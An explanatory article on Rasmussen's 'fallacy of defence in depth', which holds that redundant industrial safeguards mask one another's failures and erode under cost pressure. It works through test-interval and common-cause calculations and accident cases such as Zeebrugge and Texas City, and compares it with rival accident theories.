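# Rasmussen's fallacy of defence in depth: how redundant safeguards hide their own erosion

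## What did Rasmussen mean by the fallacy of defence in depth?

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting a hazardous system with several safeguards, so that an accident happens only if more than one fails. Nuclear power stations and large chemical plants rely on it. In the late 1980s the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that the practice has a weakness, which he called the fallacy of defence in depth. When one safeguard breaks and the others still work, the plant usually keeps running and nobody notices. Broken safeguards can therefore pile up, and people trying to save money and effort get no warning that they are reducing the plant's protection. Rasmussen held that a set of safeguards gives the safety its designers calculated only if someone keeps checking each of them. He did not want plants to have fewer safeguards.

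### How defence in depth works

A chemical plant might have a vessel in which a reaction gives off heat and a pump circulates cooling water. If the pump stops, the contents heat up and the pressure can burst the vessel. The designers add a stand-by pump that starts when the first one stops, an alarm that tells the operator to cut off the supply of chemicals, an automatic trip that cuts off the supply at a higher temperature, and a relief valve that opens if the pressure still rises. Each safeguard is a layer. A layer may be a device, a procedure, a person or a piece of software. The vessel has redundancy, which means that more than one layer can stop the same accident.

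Suppose that the cooling pump stops once a year, and that each layer fails one in ten times it is needed. One such layer would be too unreliable on its own. But if the layers fail independently, all four fail together on one occasion in ten thousand, and the vessel bursts about once in ten thousand years. Rasmussen wrote in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* (1989) that the faults must be "causally independent", meaning that one failure must not cause another and no single cause may disable several layers at once.

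Because individual faults are common, engineers can count how often pumps and alarms fail and use those counts to calculate a plant's accident rate, which they could not measure directly without running the plant for something like ten thousand years. They call this method probabilistic risk analysis. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, noted that nuclear engineers developed defence in depth systematically from the start because they could not learn from small-scale trials, since a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of fuel.

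Rasmussen was a control engineer who worked for decades at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His group first designed control and safety systems for hazardous plants. After comparing its results with accident records, the group went on to study operators, managers and regulators.

In 1962 Rasmussen and P. Timmermann studied reactor safety systems with redundant instruments. Rasmussen recalled in 1997 that engineers could easily make such systems extremely reliable with the components available, as long as the plant respected certain constraints on the policy and quality of repair. The fallacy concerns this condition. The reliability calculation assumes that someone will find and repair a failed layer, but Rasmussen came to think that the design itself makes failed layers harder to find.

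### The argument of 1989

Rasmussen presented *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* at a conference in Tokyo in September 1989. Its section "The Fallacy of the Defence in Depth Philosophy" starts from the fact that plants with layered defences very often do not respond to single faults.

In the chemical plant, a technician might test the automatic trip and forget to reconnect it. Production carries on, and even when the cooling pump stops, the stand-by pump takes over or the operator hears the alarm and cuts off the supply. The temperature never reaches the point at which the trip should act, so the trip can stay disconnected for years. This is a latent error, a fault or rule violation that stays in the system without visible effect until other failures coincide with it. The stand-by pump and the operator unintentionally hide the trip's failure by working, an effect that can be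 called masking.

Rasmussen compared this with driving through Paris in the rush hour. Drivers make slips all the time, and they survive because they see the effect of each slip at once and can correct it. A driver who drifts sideways sees the gap to the next car shrink and steers back. He wrote that people can be extremely reliable under such conditions. In a plant with defence in depth, several independent events have to coincide before anything visible changes, so the technician who forgot the trip sees no effect to correct. In control engineering terms, the loop has no feedback, and Rasmussen wrote in 1997 that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

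*Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?* (Rasmussen and Batstone, 1989), a summary of a World Bank workshop held in Washington in October 1988, reports the same contrast. A research group at the University of California, Berkeley, had studied air traffic control and flight operations on aircraft carriers, where people work close to the point of losing control and can usually recover. Rasmussen and Batstone put the failure rate of such groups at around one in ten million opportunities, without automatic safety functions. Analysts of nuclear plants usually assign an individual operator an error rate between one in ten and one in a thousand. The comparison is loose because it sets a group against an individual, and because visible hazards are not the only thing that helps a carrier crew. Crew members also watch one another's work, which is a form of redundancy, but a visible one, since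 colleagues point out the slips they see. A nuclear operator has no contact with the boundary of safe operation on an ordinary day, and so cannot develop a feel for it.

Rasmussen argued that if latent errors (hidden faults) stay in the system for long periods, the probability that enough of them coincide to release an accident is "drastically increased". He concluded that removing latent errors sooner improves a plant's safety more than making them rarer.

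Rasmussen added economic pressure to the causes described so far, forgetfulness and bad luck. Individuals look for easier ways to do their work, and a company in a competitive market has to rationalise procedures and modify equipment to survive. Both go by what they can observe. A manager who cancels a test of the relief valve sees the saving in that month's figures but no change in the plant. The limits the designers assumed, such as how often someone tests the valve, are not visible in the same way. Rasmussen reported that accident analyses typically find a "gradual erosion" of the redundant safeguards, until one more violation or faulty component is enough to cause an accident. He cited his own paper, *Approaches to the Control of the Effects of Human Error* (1987), and work by the sociologist Charles Perrow in support of this.

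The departments that should stop the erosion suffer from it too. Rasmussen expected risk management programmes to be among the first things cut under economic pressure, because a successful programme has no visible results. Rasmussen and Batstone report that J. J. Cramer, who reviewed practice in the chemical industry for the Washington workshop, made the same point.

The usual business figures don't reveal eroded safeguards either. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body of the American nuclear industry, argued in 1986 that a plant's availability, the share of time it can produce, is an indirect index of its safety, because poor availability goes with defective equipment. Rasmussen accepted that good availability is necessary for safety but denied that it is sufficient. In the vessel example, a trip that no longer works never interrupts production by mistake, so a plant with a dead trip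 may have slightly better availability than one whose trip works.

Rasmussen's claim was conditional. He wrote of "the fallacy of the defence-in-depth practice unless special management precautions are taken". By precautions he meant that once the authorities have approved a plant, its managers should treat the assumptions of the risk analysis as specifications and keep checking that the plant still meets them. He thought that few did so, because industrial management had developed in a period when companies could judge safety directly from experience. Given this condition, "fallacy" best describes the inference people make from a design's very low calculated accident rate that the plant in operation has a very low rate too.

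### Local decisions and the texts after 1989

A violation that looks inexcusable after an accident can be reasonable at the time, and even necessary to keep the work moving. The danger comes from the combination of violations, which a person making one local decision does not see. For this reason, Rasmussen rejected in 1989 the view that people who disable layers are careless and that discipline would solve the problem.

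He returned to this local adaptation in a 1990 paper for the Royal Society, *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents*, and added that it is difficult to supervise. Someone with an overview of the whole organisation might notice several layers weakening at once. But the people with that overview tend to lack the technical knowledge to keep watch, and the technicians who have that knowledge each see only one part of the plant.

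By 1997 Rasmussen had reduced the argument to a single paragraph in a wider model, in which pressure to save cost and effort moves everyday work toward the limit of safe operation. He wrote that where defences are redundant, a local violation of one has "no immediate, visible effect". He also made explicit what the 1989 paper had left implicit, that how far one person can safely go depends on what other people have done to the other layers. A supervisor who postpones the test of the relief valve takes a small risk if the trip works and a large one if it does not, and has no way of knowing whether it works. Defences are therefore "likely to degenerate systematically through time" when pressure toward cost-effectiveness dominates. Removing the immediate trigger of the resulting accident would probably only postpone it, since another ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour would set it off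 later.

Rasmussen does not use the word "fallacy" in the 1997 paper, but he keeps the idea and its condition, writing that the success of defence in depth "depends on an effective risk management". He is also more exact there about what designers assume. They suppose that the people running a plant can and will verify the failure rate of each defence during operation, even though nobody can observe the rate at which all of them fail together. If the checks lapse, the estimate of "once in ten thousand years" is no longer supported, because it came from multiplying those individual rates.

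In 1990 Rasmussen credited the phrase to a 1988 keynote address, a year before it appeared in a heading of the Tokyo paper. The Technical University of Denmark's publication database lists a text with the keynote's title, Rasmussen (1988), in *Safety Control and Risk Management*, under the World Bank workshop. The 1990 paper instead cites a volume from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, so he may have used the text more than once. The abstract in the database matches the Tokyo paper's almost word for word, which suggests that the two texts made much the same argument, but neither abstract mentions the fallacy. The 1988 date for the phrase therefore rests on Rasmussen's later attribution.

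### The argument in steps

Rasmussen never set the argument out as premises and a conclusion. Put together from the texts of 1989 to 1997, it runs as follows.

1. The calculated accident rate holds only if the layers fail independently of one another and someone soon finds and repairs each failed layer. (Design)
2. Where there is redundancy, the failure of one layer usually has no visible effect as long as other layers work. (Design)
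3. People correct their errors reliably when they see the effects at once, and much less reliably when they do not. (People and organisations)
4. Companies under competitive pressure, and the individuals in them, keep changing how they work in order to save cost and effort, and they go by the results they can see. (People and organisations)
5. Nobody in the organisation checks the state of each layer separately. (People and organisations)

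Failed and weakened layers of defence accumulate, making the plant less safe than calculated while it appears to run as well as ever.

The claim that redundancy hides failures is a generalisation about typical designs, which Rasmussen qualified with "very often" and "probably". A trip that tests itself every hour and sounds a buzzer when the test fails does not hide its own failure, so the argument is much weaker for a plant full of such devices. Whether anyone checks the safeguards also depends on the company. Where managers have every layer tested on schedule and act on the results, the conclusion does not follow, and Rasmussen allowed for this with the word "unless".

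Economic pressure explains why several safeguards may weaken together. Even without it, technicians would forget to reconnect trips, the trips would stay disconnected, and accidents would be more frequent than calculated. But those failures could still be independent of one another, and an engineer could then correct the calculation by using a longer, more realistic repair time. That correction is not enough under cost pressure, because a company that cuts its maintenance budget may drop the alarm test, the trip test and the valve test in the same year, weakening all the layers for a shared reason. Rasmussen relied on this point in 1997, when he wrote that court reports on several major accidents showed "a systematic migration of organisational behaviour toward accident" rather than a coincidence of independent failures. If he was right, multiplying the failure rates of the separate layers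 underestimates the chance of an accident, even when each rate is correct on average.

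## How does redundancy let safeguards erode, and what would reveal it?

In 1997 Rasmussen described everyday work as a point that moves within a space with three boundaries. One is the cost beyond which the company fails, another is the effort beyond which the staff cannot keep up, and the third is the limit of safe operation. An accident may follow if work crosses the third boundary at a place where people cannot recover. Within these limits the staff have a lot of freedom in how they do a job.

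### Migration toward the boundary

Work varies from day to day. When a pump is out for repair or a delivery comes late, people try another way of doing things. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the Brownian movement of molecules in a gas. On their own they would have no overall direction, but people keep the ones that save effort, and managers encourage the ones that save money. Rasmussen called these pressures the effort gradient and the cost gradient. They push work away from overload and economic failure, and so toward the limit of safe operation. Rasmussen thought this migration toward the boundary was very likely but not inevitable, since a safety campaign can push the other way for as long as it lasts.

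Nobody knows exactly where the limit of safe operation lies, so organisations settle on a working limit some way inside it. In *Going solid*, a paper on hospital safety, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) called this working limit the marginal boundary. It moves inward in one step after a widely reported accident, then creeps outward during a long period without accidents, because people occasionally cross it without harm and the crossing becomes normal. In one case, a surgical team anaesthetised a patient before an intensive-care bed was free, because doing so had become routine. The patient due to leave that bed got worse, and the team had to call off the operation.

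All of this can happen without redundancy. But where several layers mask one another's failures, people can exceed the limit designers assumed for one layer without an incident, so the marginal boundary can keep creeping. The real limit also moves whenever someone else's layer weakens.

### Simulating the drift

In 2021, Bradley Morrison and Robert Wears turned this account into a computer simulation using system dynamics, a method for modelling quantities that feed back on one another. Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*. Morrison and Wears merged workload and cost into a single pressure and placed the organisation on one vertical axis, where higher means safer. When the organisation dips below the marginal boundary without an accident, the pressure for safety rises at once, but the boundary also moves down.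 The same way of working then looks further from danger, and the pressure for safety weakens. Expectations of efficiency adapt similarly, since a level of output reached once without an accident becomes the new standard.

The simulated organisation drifted toward the safety boundary much as Rasmussen described. This shows that his assumptions are enough to produce drift. The result is weak evidence about real companies, because Morrison and Wears built those assumptions into the model.

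Nizar and colleagues extended the model to shipping, where managers ashore direct crews they rarely see. A short-handed crew takes shortcuts and often doesn't report them. In one scenario the managers set priorities without knowing about the shortcuts, and in the other they knew what the crew did. Over ten simulated years the uninformed company had 8.6 accidents on average and the informed one 5.0, a reduction of 42%. Over one year the averages were 0.40 and 0.26, a difference that could be chance with 100 runs of each scenario. Nizar and colleagues assumed the parameter values, which have no units, so the percentages do not predict what better information would achieve on real ships. The model also has a single safety boundary with no layers behind it, so a simpler calculation is more useful for seeing what redundancy contributes.

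### Three layers and the interval between tests

In the chemical plant, the stand-by pump takes over nearly every time the cooling pump fails, so the alarm, the automatic trip and the relief valve may not be needed for years. Suppose that each of these three layers fails independently at a rate λ of 0.1 a year, or once in ten years on average, and that a failure stays hidden until someone tests the layer. Technicians test all three on the same day every T years and immediately repair any that have failed.

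At a time t after the test, a given layer has failed with probability 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as λt is small. The chance that all three are down is then about (λt)³. Averaged over the whole interval, from t = 0 to t = T, this comes to

(λT)³ / 4.

With monthly tests the result is 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in seven million. With yearly tests it is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 4,000. Testing one-twelfth as often makes the failure of all three layers 12³ = 1,728 times more likely. If nobody tests the layers for ten years, the approximation no longer holds, but the exact expression (1 − e⁻¹)³ gives about 25% at the end of the tenth year. If the cooling pump and the stand-by pump both failed then, the vessel would have a one-in-four chance of bursting.

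Safeguards can erode without a dramatic decision. A plant under cost pressure might let the interval grow from one month to two, then four, then eight. Each step saves money but multiplies the chance of a triple failure by eight, so after three steps the chance is 512 times what it was.

The calculation also quantifies the dependence on other people's layers. If the relief valve has stuck, protection depends on the alarm and the trip. The chance that both are down when needed is about (λT)²/3, which is one in 43,000 if colleagues test them every month and one in 300 if they test them once a year. If both have already failed, the next double pump failure bursts the vessel.

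An engineer who multiplies the average failure probabilities of the layers gets too low a figure even here, where the faults are independent. Each layer is down for a fraction λT/2 of the time, so the product for three layers is (λT)³/8, half the correct value. The product is too low because layers tested on the same day are all most likely to be down at the same time, just before the next test. Spreading the three tests evenly over the interval lowers the correct figure to (λT)³/12 without adding tests.

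Rasmussen's advice in 1989 was to shorten the life of latent errors rather than make them rarer. The formula contains only the product λT, so halving the fault rate helps exactly as much as halving the test interval, and the advice depends on which is easier to change. A manager can move from yearly to monthly tests by changing a schedule, but would struggle to find a valve twelve times as reliable. Rasmussen had a further reason in the case of human errors. People learn their work by trying things out, so he thought an organisation neither can nor should stop them from changing procedures, and has to be good at finding and correcting the mistakes that result.

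### Common-cause failure

The calculation so far assumes that the layers fail independently. In a common-cause failure, several layers fail for the same reason. For example, the alarm and the trip might rely on the same temperature sensor, or a technician might calibrate all the instruments against a faulty gauge.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of each layer's faults are of this kind and disable all three layers together. Such faults occur at a rate of 0.005 a year, and each stays hidden for an average of T/2, half the interval between tests. They therefore disable all three layers for a fraction 0.005 × T/2 of the time.

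| Testing | Chance that all three are down, independent faults only | The same, with 5% common-cause faults |
|---|---|---|
| Every month (average) | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Every year (average) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| None for ten years (at the end) | 25% | 27% |

With monthly tests, common-cause faults account for almost all the risk. A single layer tested monthly is down about 0.4% of the time. Two more layers would cut the system's downtime by a factor of nearly 29,000 if all faults were independent, but only by a factor of about 20 if one fault in twenty is shared. A fourth layer exposed to the same shared faults would change almost nothing. The plant would gain more from a spring-operated relief valve that needs no sensor or electricity.

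Going from yearly to monthly tests still cuts the risk, but by a factor of about 13 instead of 1,728. In the plant that nobody has tested for ten years, the 5% hardly matters, because ordinary independent faults have had time to pile up. A company that lets its tests lapse can lose the benefit of its redundancy without any common-cause fault in the equipment.

### What a clean record is worth

Years without an accident are weaker evidence that a plant's safeguards work than its managers may think. Suppose one plant has three independent layers of protection, each of which fails 5% of the times it is needed, and a second plant has the same three layers but two of them no longer work. The probability of getting through ten occasions when protection is needed without an accident is 0.999 for the first plant and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, for the second.

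Ten successes in a row are therefore only about 1.7 times as likely in the sound plant. An inspector who initially thought both conditions equally likely should now see a 63% chance that the plant is sound. To reach 95%, the inspector would have to see 58 occasions without an accident. At one such occasion a year, that would take 58 years, which is longer than most plants operate. Testing each layer once could show within a day whether the plant is sound.

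The record is more useful if staff note which layer stopped each event. When the relief valve opens, the layers in front of it have probably failed, and an investigation can find out why. Failures are hardest to detect when only the first layer still works, because it handles every disturbance and nothing in the log shows that the layers behind it have failed.

### Tests and running risk analysis

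A proof test checks a safeguard for hidden faults. Proof tests take working hours and sometimes require a shutdown, and they can cause faults, as when a technician forgets to reconnect the trip. If technicians leave each layer disabled after one test in a hundred, the chance that all three layers are down cannot fall below one in a million, however often they test. That is seven times the chance with perfect monthly tests, and it assumes that the slips are independent. A tired technician who tests all three layers on the same afternoon may well repeat the mistake. Having different people test different layers on different days reduces that risk, though it is less convenient.

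Managers also need to know what several faults mean together. Rasmussen pointed out in 1989 that they cannot read the safety report for every decision. He proposed software that would warn them when the plant no longer met an assumption of its risk analysis and show an index of the current level of safety. Since fully analysing one plant is very expensive, he suggested that companies adapt a standard analysis for each type of chemical plant. In 1997 he added that a running analysis would be much simpler than the one needed to approve a design, because analysts could collect data on how operators and managers behave instead of predicting it. But software can only check assumptions somebody has written down, and Rasmussen called the identification of hazards "an art rather than a systematic science" in 1989.

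The nuclear industry has since developed tools of this sort. Favarò and Saleh (2014), in *Observability-in-Depth*, describe "living" risk assessments, which analysts update as a plant changes, and risk monitors, which calculate the risk of the plant's present configuration. Planners use risk monitors to avoid taking several important components out of service at once. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a related method, in which engineers divide a safety target for the whole system among its barriers and then check each barrier's performance in operation against its share of the target.

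These tools are only as accurate as the information people give them. If everyone believes the disconnected trip is connected, the risk monitor counts it as working.

### Observability-in-depth

To remedy this problem, Francesca Favarò and Joseph Saleh, engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed observability-in-depth. It means monitoring every layer, and any other condition that could contribute to an accident, so that a hazardous state cannot stay hidden. They compare the actual hazard level at time t, H(t), with the level that operators believe to be present, Ĥ(t). The aim is to keep the gap between them small, and to close it completely whenever a layer is breached, so that operators learn of the breach while they still have time to act. A shorter conference paper, *Towards the development of the Observability-in-Depth Safety Principle for the Nuclear Industry*, adds that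 no layer should conceal the breach of another.

The name comes from control theory, in which a system is observable if an engineer can work out its internal state from its inputs and outputs. But no calculation from the plant's ordinary readings can detect latent errors such as the disconnected trip, so somebody has to inspect the trip or fit a sensor to it. Some layers also hide the hazard itself. When miners seal off an abandoned section of a coal mine, the seal protects them from the gas behind it but also keeps them from noticing that methane has built up to an explosive level.

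In the chemical plant, observability-in-depth might mean a control-room light that comes on when the trip is disconnected, and a message to the maintenance manager each time the stand-by pump has to start. Favarò and Saleh think plants differ too much for regulators to prescribe such measures in detail. They suggest that regulators could instead require designers and operators to show, in a safety case, that they can see the state of each layer.

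Besides the sensors themselves, monitoring requires someone to read the signals and act on them. The sensors also need proof tests, because they can fail as silently as the layers they monitor. At Three Mile Island in 1979, control-room instruments indicated that a relief valve had closed when it was stuck open. A wrong reading like this can be worse than none, because operators who know they have no information may go and look.

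### Visible boundaries and wider margins

Rasmussen thought the most promising approach was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people doing the work, and to let them practise coping near those boundaries. He expected this to save money as well, because staff who know where the limit is can work closer to it, and more safely, than staff who rely on a large fixed margin. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Learning From All Operations* (2022) applies a similar idea to aviation. It recommends studying ordinary flights as well as accidents, to learn how people respond to pressure and whether operations are moving toward higher risk. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that somebody in the organisation must be explicitly responsible for watching for such movement.

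It is not always clear what to measure. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, discusses this problem for software companies, where many available figures are shares of a total, such as how engineers divide their effort between tasks. When one share rises, another has to fall, and ordinary anomaly detection can fail to distinguish a harmless shift from a build-up of risk. The software also changes so quickly that a monitoring scheme may be out of date before the rare event it is meant to predict.

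A company could instead leave the boundaries invisible and widen the margin, for example by adding another layer. Rasmussen warned that people are likely to use up the extra margin, and gave radar and anti-lock car brakes as examples. A captain who can follow other ships on radar can keep up speed in fog, so the owner gets faster voyages, but the risk of collision may be no lower than before. Cook and Rasmussen expected the same of information technology in hospitals, where creep of the marginal boundary may offset the gain in safety.

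The net effect depends partly on how easily people can recover once something goes wrong. Rasmussen noted that an improvement can make a system less safe if it narrows the zone in which recovery is possible or makes loss of control more sudden. If the chemical company installs a faster trip and then runs the vessel hotter because of it, the operators will have less time to act when the trip fails.

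## Do real accidents bear the argument out, and how does it differ from rival theories?

Rasmussen took most of his evidence from accident inquiries. The cases he named in 1997 included the gas leak at Bhopal in India, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge in Belgium. Such cases need careful reading, because a failed layer can stay unrepaired either when other layers mask the failure or when people know about it and do nothing. People can neglect a known failure even in a plant with a single safeguard, so only masking supports the claim that redundancy itself conceals decay.

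### Zeebrugge, 1987

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The accident killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987), a summary by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. A judge, Barry Sheen, led the inquiry.

KentOnline's *Zeebrugge ferry disaster* recounts that the assistant boatswain, who should have closed the doors, had fallen asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, the next layer of defence, reported nothing to the captain, and the captain did not ask. According to the UK P&I Club's *The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, the captain was following the practice of all the ship's earlier captains, which the company's senior captain had approved. The company's standing orders did not mention the doors.

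A light on the bridge could have shown the captain that the doors were open. Crews had asked for one, and a manager had replied, "Nice, but don't we pay someone to do this?" (Los Angeles Times, *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's ‘Sloppiness’*). The last protection was the height of the doors above the water. The bow sat low that evening because the tide was unusually high and the berth did not suit the ship, as the psychologist James Reason noted in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990).

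The company's ferries had sailed with bow or stern doors open at least five times before. None of those sailings ended in disaster, presumably because the doors were high enough above the water. Crews reported some of the incidents to management, but management did not warn the captains of the other ferries. The captain of the Herald therefore had no sign that the check on the doors was unreliable. The managers had both the incident reports and the request for lights, so neglect explains their case better than a hidden weakness does. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge Blames ‘Sloppiness’ in Ferry Wreck* quoted Sheen as accusing the owners of "staggering complacency".

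Rasmussen drew the accident as a tree of decisions in six areas: vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and the running of the ship. One department moved the Herald to the Zeebrugge route, others let it carry excess loads, and the schedule put the crew under time pressure. Nobody in one department could see what the others had done to the ship's defences. The inquiry's findings fit this part of his argument well.

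The missing indicator lights and standing order on the doors fit the idea of erosion less well, because the company had never introduced them. Excess load is one of the branches in Rasmussen's tree, but Sheen found that although the ship was overweight, this did not trigger the disaster.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such discharges, and out of the drum's stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board published its investigation report in 2007.

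Several layers should have revealed the rising level:

- The level transmitter covered only the bottom few feet of a tower 170 feet high. It showed a slowly falling level while the tower filled.
- One high-level alarm sounded, but operators had become used to exceeding that level during start-ups.
- A separate high-level alarm stayed silent.
- The sight glass, through which operators could have checked the level by eye, was too dirty to read.
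- The high-level alarm on the blowdown drum also failed to sound.

The start-up involved open neglect, because staff had already reported the faults in the transmitter and the sight glass, and supervisors went ahead before technicians had finished testing the alarms. The silent alarms are closer to masking, since without a test, operators cannot tell whether an alarm is silent because the level is normal or because the switch has stuck. These hidden faults mattered so much because people had tolerated the visible faults, so the operators had no reliable way to notice the level.

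The Board found that cost-cutting and production pressure had weakened safety at the refinery, and that managers had relied on a low rate of personal injuries as a sign that the plant was safe. Rasmussen expected this error, since it is easier to count injuries than to assess the condition of a standby alarm.

The Boeing 737's rudder control is a purer example of masking, because a failure could stay hidden without anyone being careless. The control had two slides, a main one and a reserve. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration criticised this design in 1995 because the reserve slide could fail silently and leave the aircraft "a single failure away from disaster" for long periods.

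### Reason's figures on nuclear plants

Individual accidents cannot show how common latent errors are, so Reason turned to an analysis of 180 significant events that nuclear plants reported in 1983 and 1984. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, had identified 387 root causes for these events.

| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Human performance | 52% |
| Design deficiencies | 33% |
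| Manufacturing deficiencies | 7% |
| External causes | 3% |
| Other or unknown | 5% |

Reason concluded that people had created at least 92% of the causes and that operators had initiated only about 8%. Most of the rest came from maintenance or managers' decisions. He does not show how he reached the 8%, but it may be the share of causes that were failures to follow procedures. Those failures made up 16% of the human performance problems, which were 52% of all causes, and 16% of 52% is 8.3%. If so, the figure leaves out any operator errors that the analysts classified as miscommunication or lack of knowledge.

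The figures support Reason's view that most causes arise away from the control room. They provide little evidence about masking, because they do not record how long each fault had been present, whether another layer had hidden it, or how many similar faults existed in plants that reported no event. The 180 events were also not major accidents. Reason's remark on maintenance is closer to Rasmussen's argument. He notes that two other studies had found simple omissions to be the largest category of human problem in nuclear plants. A technician who forgets to reconnect a trip makes an error of this kind.

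### When people check each other

Organisations often add a person as an extra layer, such as a second inspector who repeats the work of the first. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that this can weaken both checks through what he called social shirking, where each person does less because they expect the other to make up for it.

If an inspector working alone misses 10% of faults, two such inspectors working independently would miss 1%. If each relaxes because of the other and misses 20%, together they miss 4%, which is still better than one inspector alone. If each misses about 32%, the pair is no better than one careful inspector. Shirking has to be severe before a second inspector becomes useless, but even mild shirking makes the real benefit smaller than the calculated one. Downer's review of Sagan's argument gives no measurements of how much people relax, so it does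 not establish the size of the effect in real plants.

People can also connect layers that the designers meant to keep separate. Maintenance staff once refitted the oil lines on all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner without the rubber seals that prevent leaks, and all three lost oil pressure in flight. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft on long ocean routes must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. That rule helps prevent the same mistake from being repeated on both engines, but it does not reveal a mistake that has already been made.

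### Rival theories of accidents

Several other writers have explained why well-protected systems fail. Charles Perrow developed the theory of normal accidents after the Three Mile Island accident. Reason wrote about latent failures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance in her study of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker described drift into failure.

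| Theory | Cause of the accident | Effect of redundancy | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallacy of defence in depth | Layers weaken unnoticed under pressure of cost and effort | Hides failed layers | Fewer accidents where someone tests every layer |
| Normal accidents | Faults interact in ways nobody foresaw | Adds parts and interactions, and encourages risk-taking | Accidents even in well-run plants, if they are complex and tightly coupled |
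| Latent failures | Old faults and decisions combine with a local trigger | Stops single failures but makes the system opaque | More accidents where there are more latent failures |
| Normalisation of deviance | People come to accept a known abnormality | Makes the abnormality seem tolerable | Warnings on record that experts had explained away |
| Drift into failure | Small, locally reasonable steps add up | Adds connections that nobody fully understands | Large accidents in organisations with good safety records |

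Perrow's theory rests on two properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recounts one of his examples of a safety feature that caused harm. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium in the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra precaution. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

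Downer gives a numerical example of the same effect. Suppose that an aircraft can fly on one engine, that each engine fails on one flight in ten, and that one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8% per flight. With four, it is 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Redundancy can therefore do harm from the day it is installed, without any hidden erosion, and Rasmussen's argument does not cover this.

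Rasmussen partly agreed with Perrow. In his 1990 paper for the Royal Society, he called catastrophic breakdown "a normal feature" of such systems. But Perrow concluded that society should not build some of them, while Rasmussen thought managers could control the erosion by making the limits of safe operation visible. Which of them is right depends on what causes most accidents, because better testing finds a disconnected trip but does little to prevent an interaction that nobody has imagined.

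Reason is closer to Rasmussen, and both took part in the 1988 World Bank workshop. Reason wrote that layered defences make a system opaque to the people who control it, and compared latent failures to pathogens that lie dormant in the body. His account later became the Swiss cheese model, which shows each layer as a slice with holes. In the model, an accident happens when the holes line up. *Good and bad reasons*, by Larouzee and Le Coze, traces the first version to a drawing that Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall made on a paper napkin in a pub in 1987.

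Reason's Swiss cheese model shows that defences have holes but, unlike Rasmussen's argument, does not explain why the holes grow. Reason also admitted that no standard scientific test could refute the model. Rasmussen's claim is easier to test, since inspectors could check whether standby layers in ordinary plants deteriorate over the years.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has dismissed the Swiss cheese model as a new version of a 1930s theory in which accidents resemble a row of falling dominoes. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that this confuses sufficient causes with necessary ones. A falling domino is enough to bring down the next, whereas the failure of one barrier is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier normally holds. Hopkins agrees with Rasmussen that major accidents happen because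 "the barriers, that were supposed to be in place, were not", rather than through an extremely unlikely coincidence.

In Vaughan's case, redundancy misled people differently, by making a visible fault look acceptable rather than hiding it. NASA's engineers had long known of problems with the O-rings, rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each had a second ring behind it, and no failure had breached both. The managers who launched Challenger in cold weather in January 1986 trusted the second ring to hold if the first did not. Both failed, and the crew of seven died. Checking each layer would not have been enough without someone willing to act on the result.

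Dekker's theory of drift builds on Rasmussen's picture of work migrating toward a boundary, but he is more sceptical of formal checking. In *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, Dekker and Pitzer (2015) argue that audits and safety paperwork can take the place of real knowledge of risk. They cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, in which fatality rates were higher where people reported fewer incidents (a correlation of −0.82). Under-reporting could explain much of this. The finding is still a warning for anyone who follows Rasmussen's advice, because someone can sign the test sheet for the relief valve without testing the valve.

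### Hindsight and the missing cases

After an accident, an investigator can connect every postponed repair into a path that leads to it. Dekker and Pitzer argue that this makes accidents seem more predictable than they were. Hopkins answers that hindsight is a bias when the aim is to assign blame but helps when the aim is prevention, since it shows what people at the time could not see. This is a good reason to investigate accidents, but it does not support the broader claim that defences usually degenerate, because knowing what would have prevented one accident does not show how common the same weakness is elsewhere.

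To test whether erosion raises the risk of an accident, one would have to look at plants that had no accident. Dekker and Pitzer point out that people also break rules when no accident follows. Accident reports can show how common eroded layers are among plants that had an accident, but not among all plants. Suppose investigators find eroded layers in 90% of plants that had an accident. If 90% of all plants have eroded layers, erosion makes no difference to the risk. If only 30% do, eroded plants have accidents 21 times as often as sound ones.

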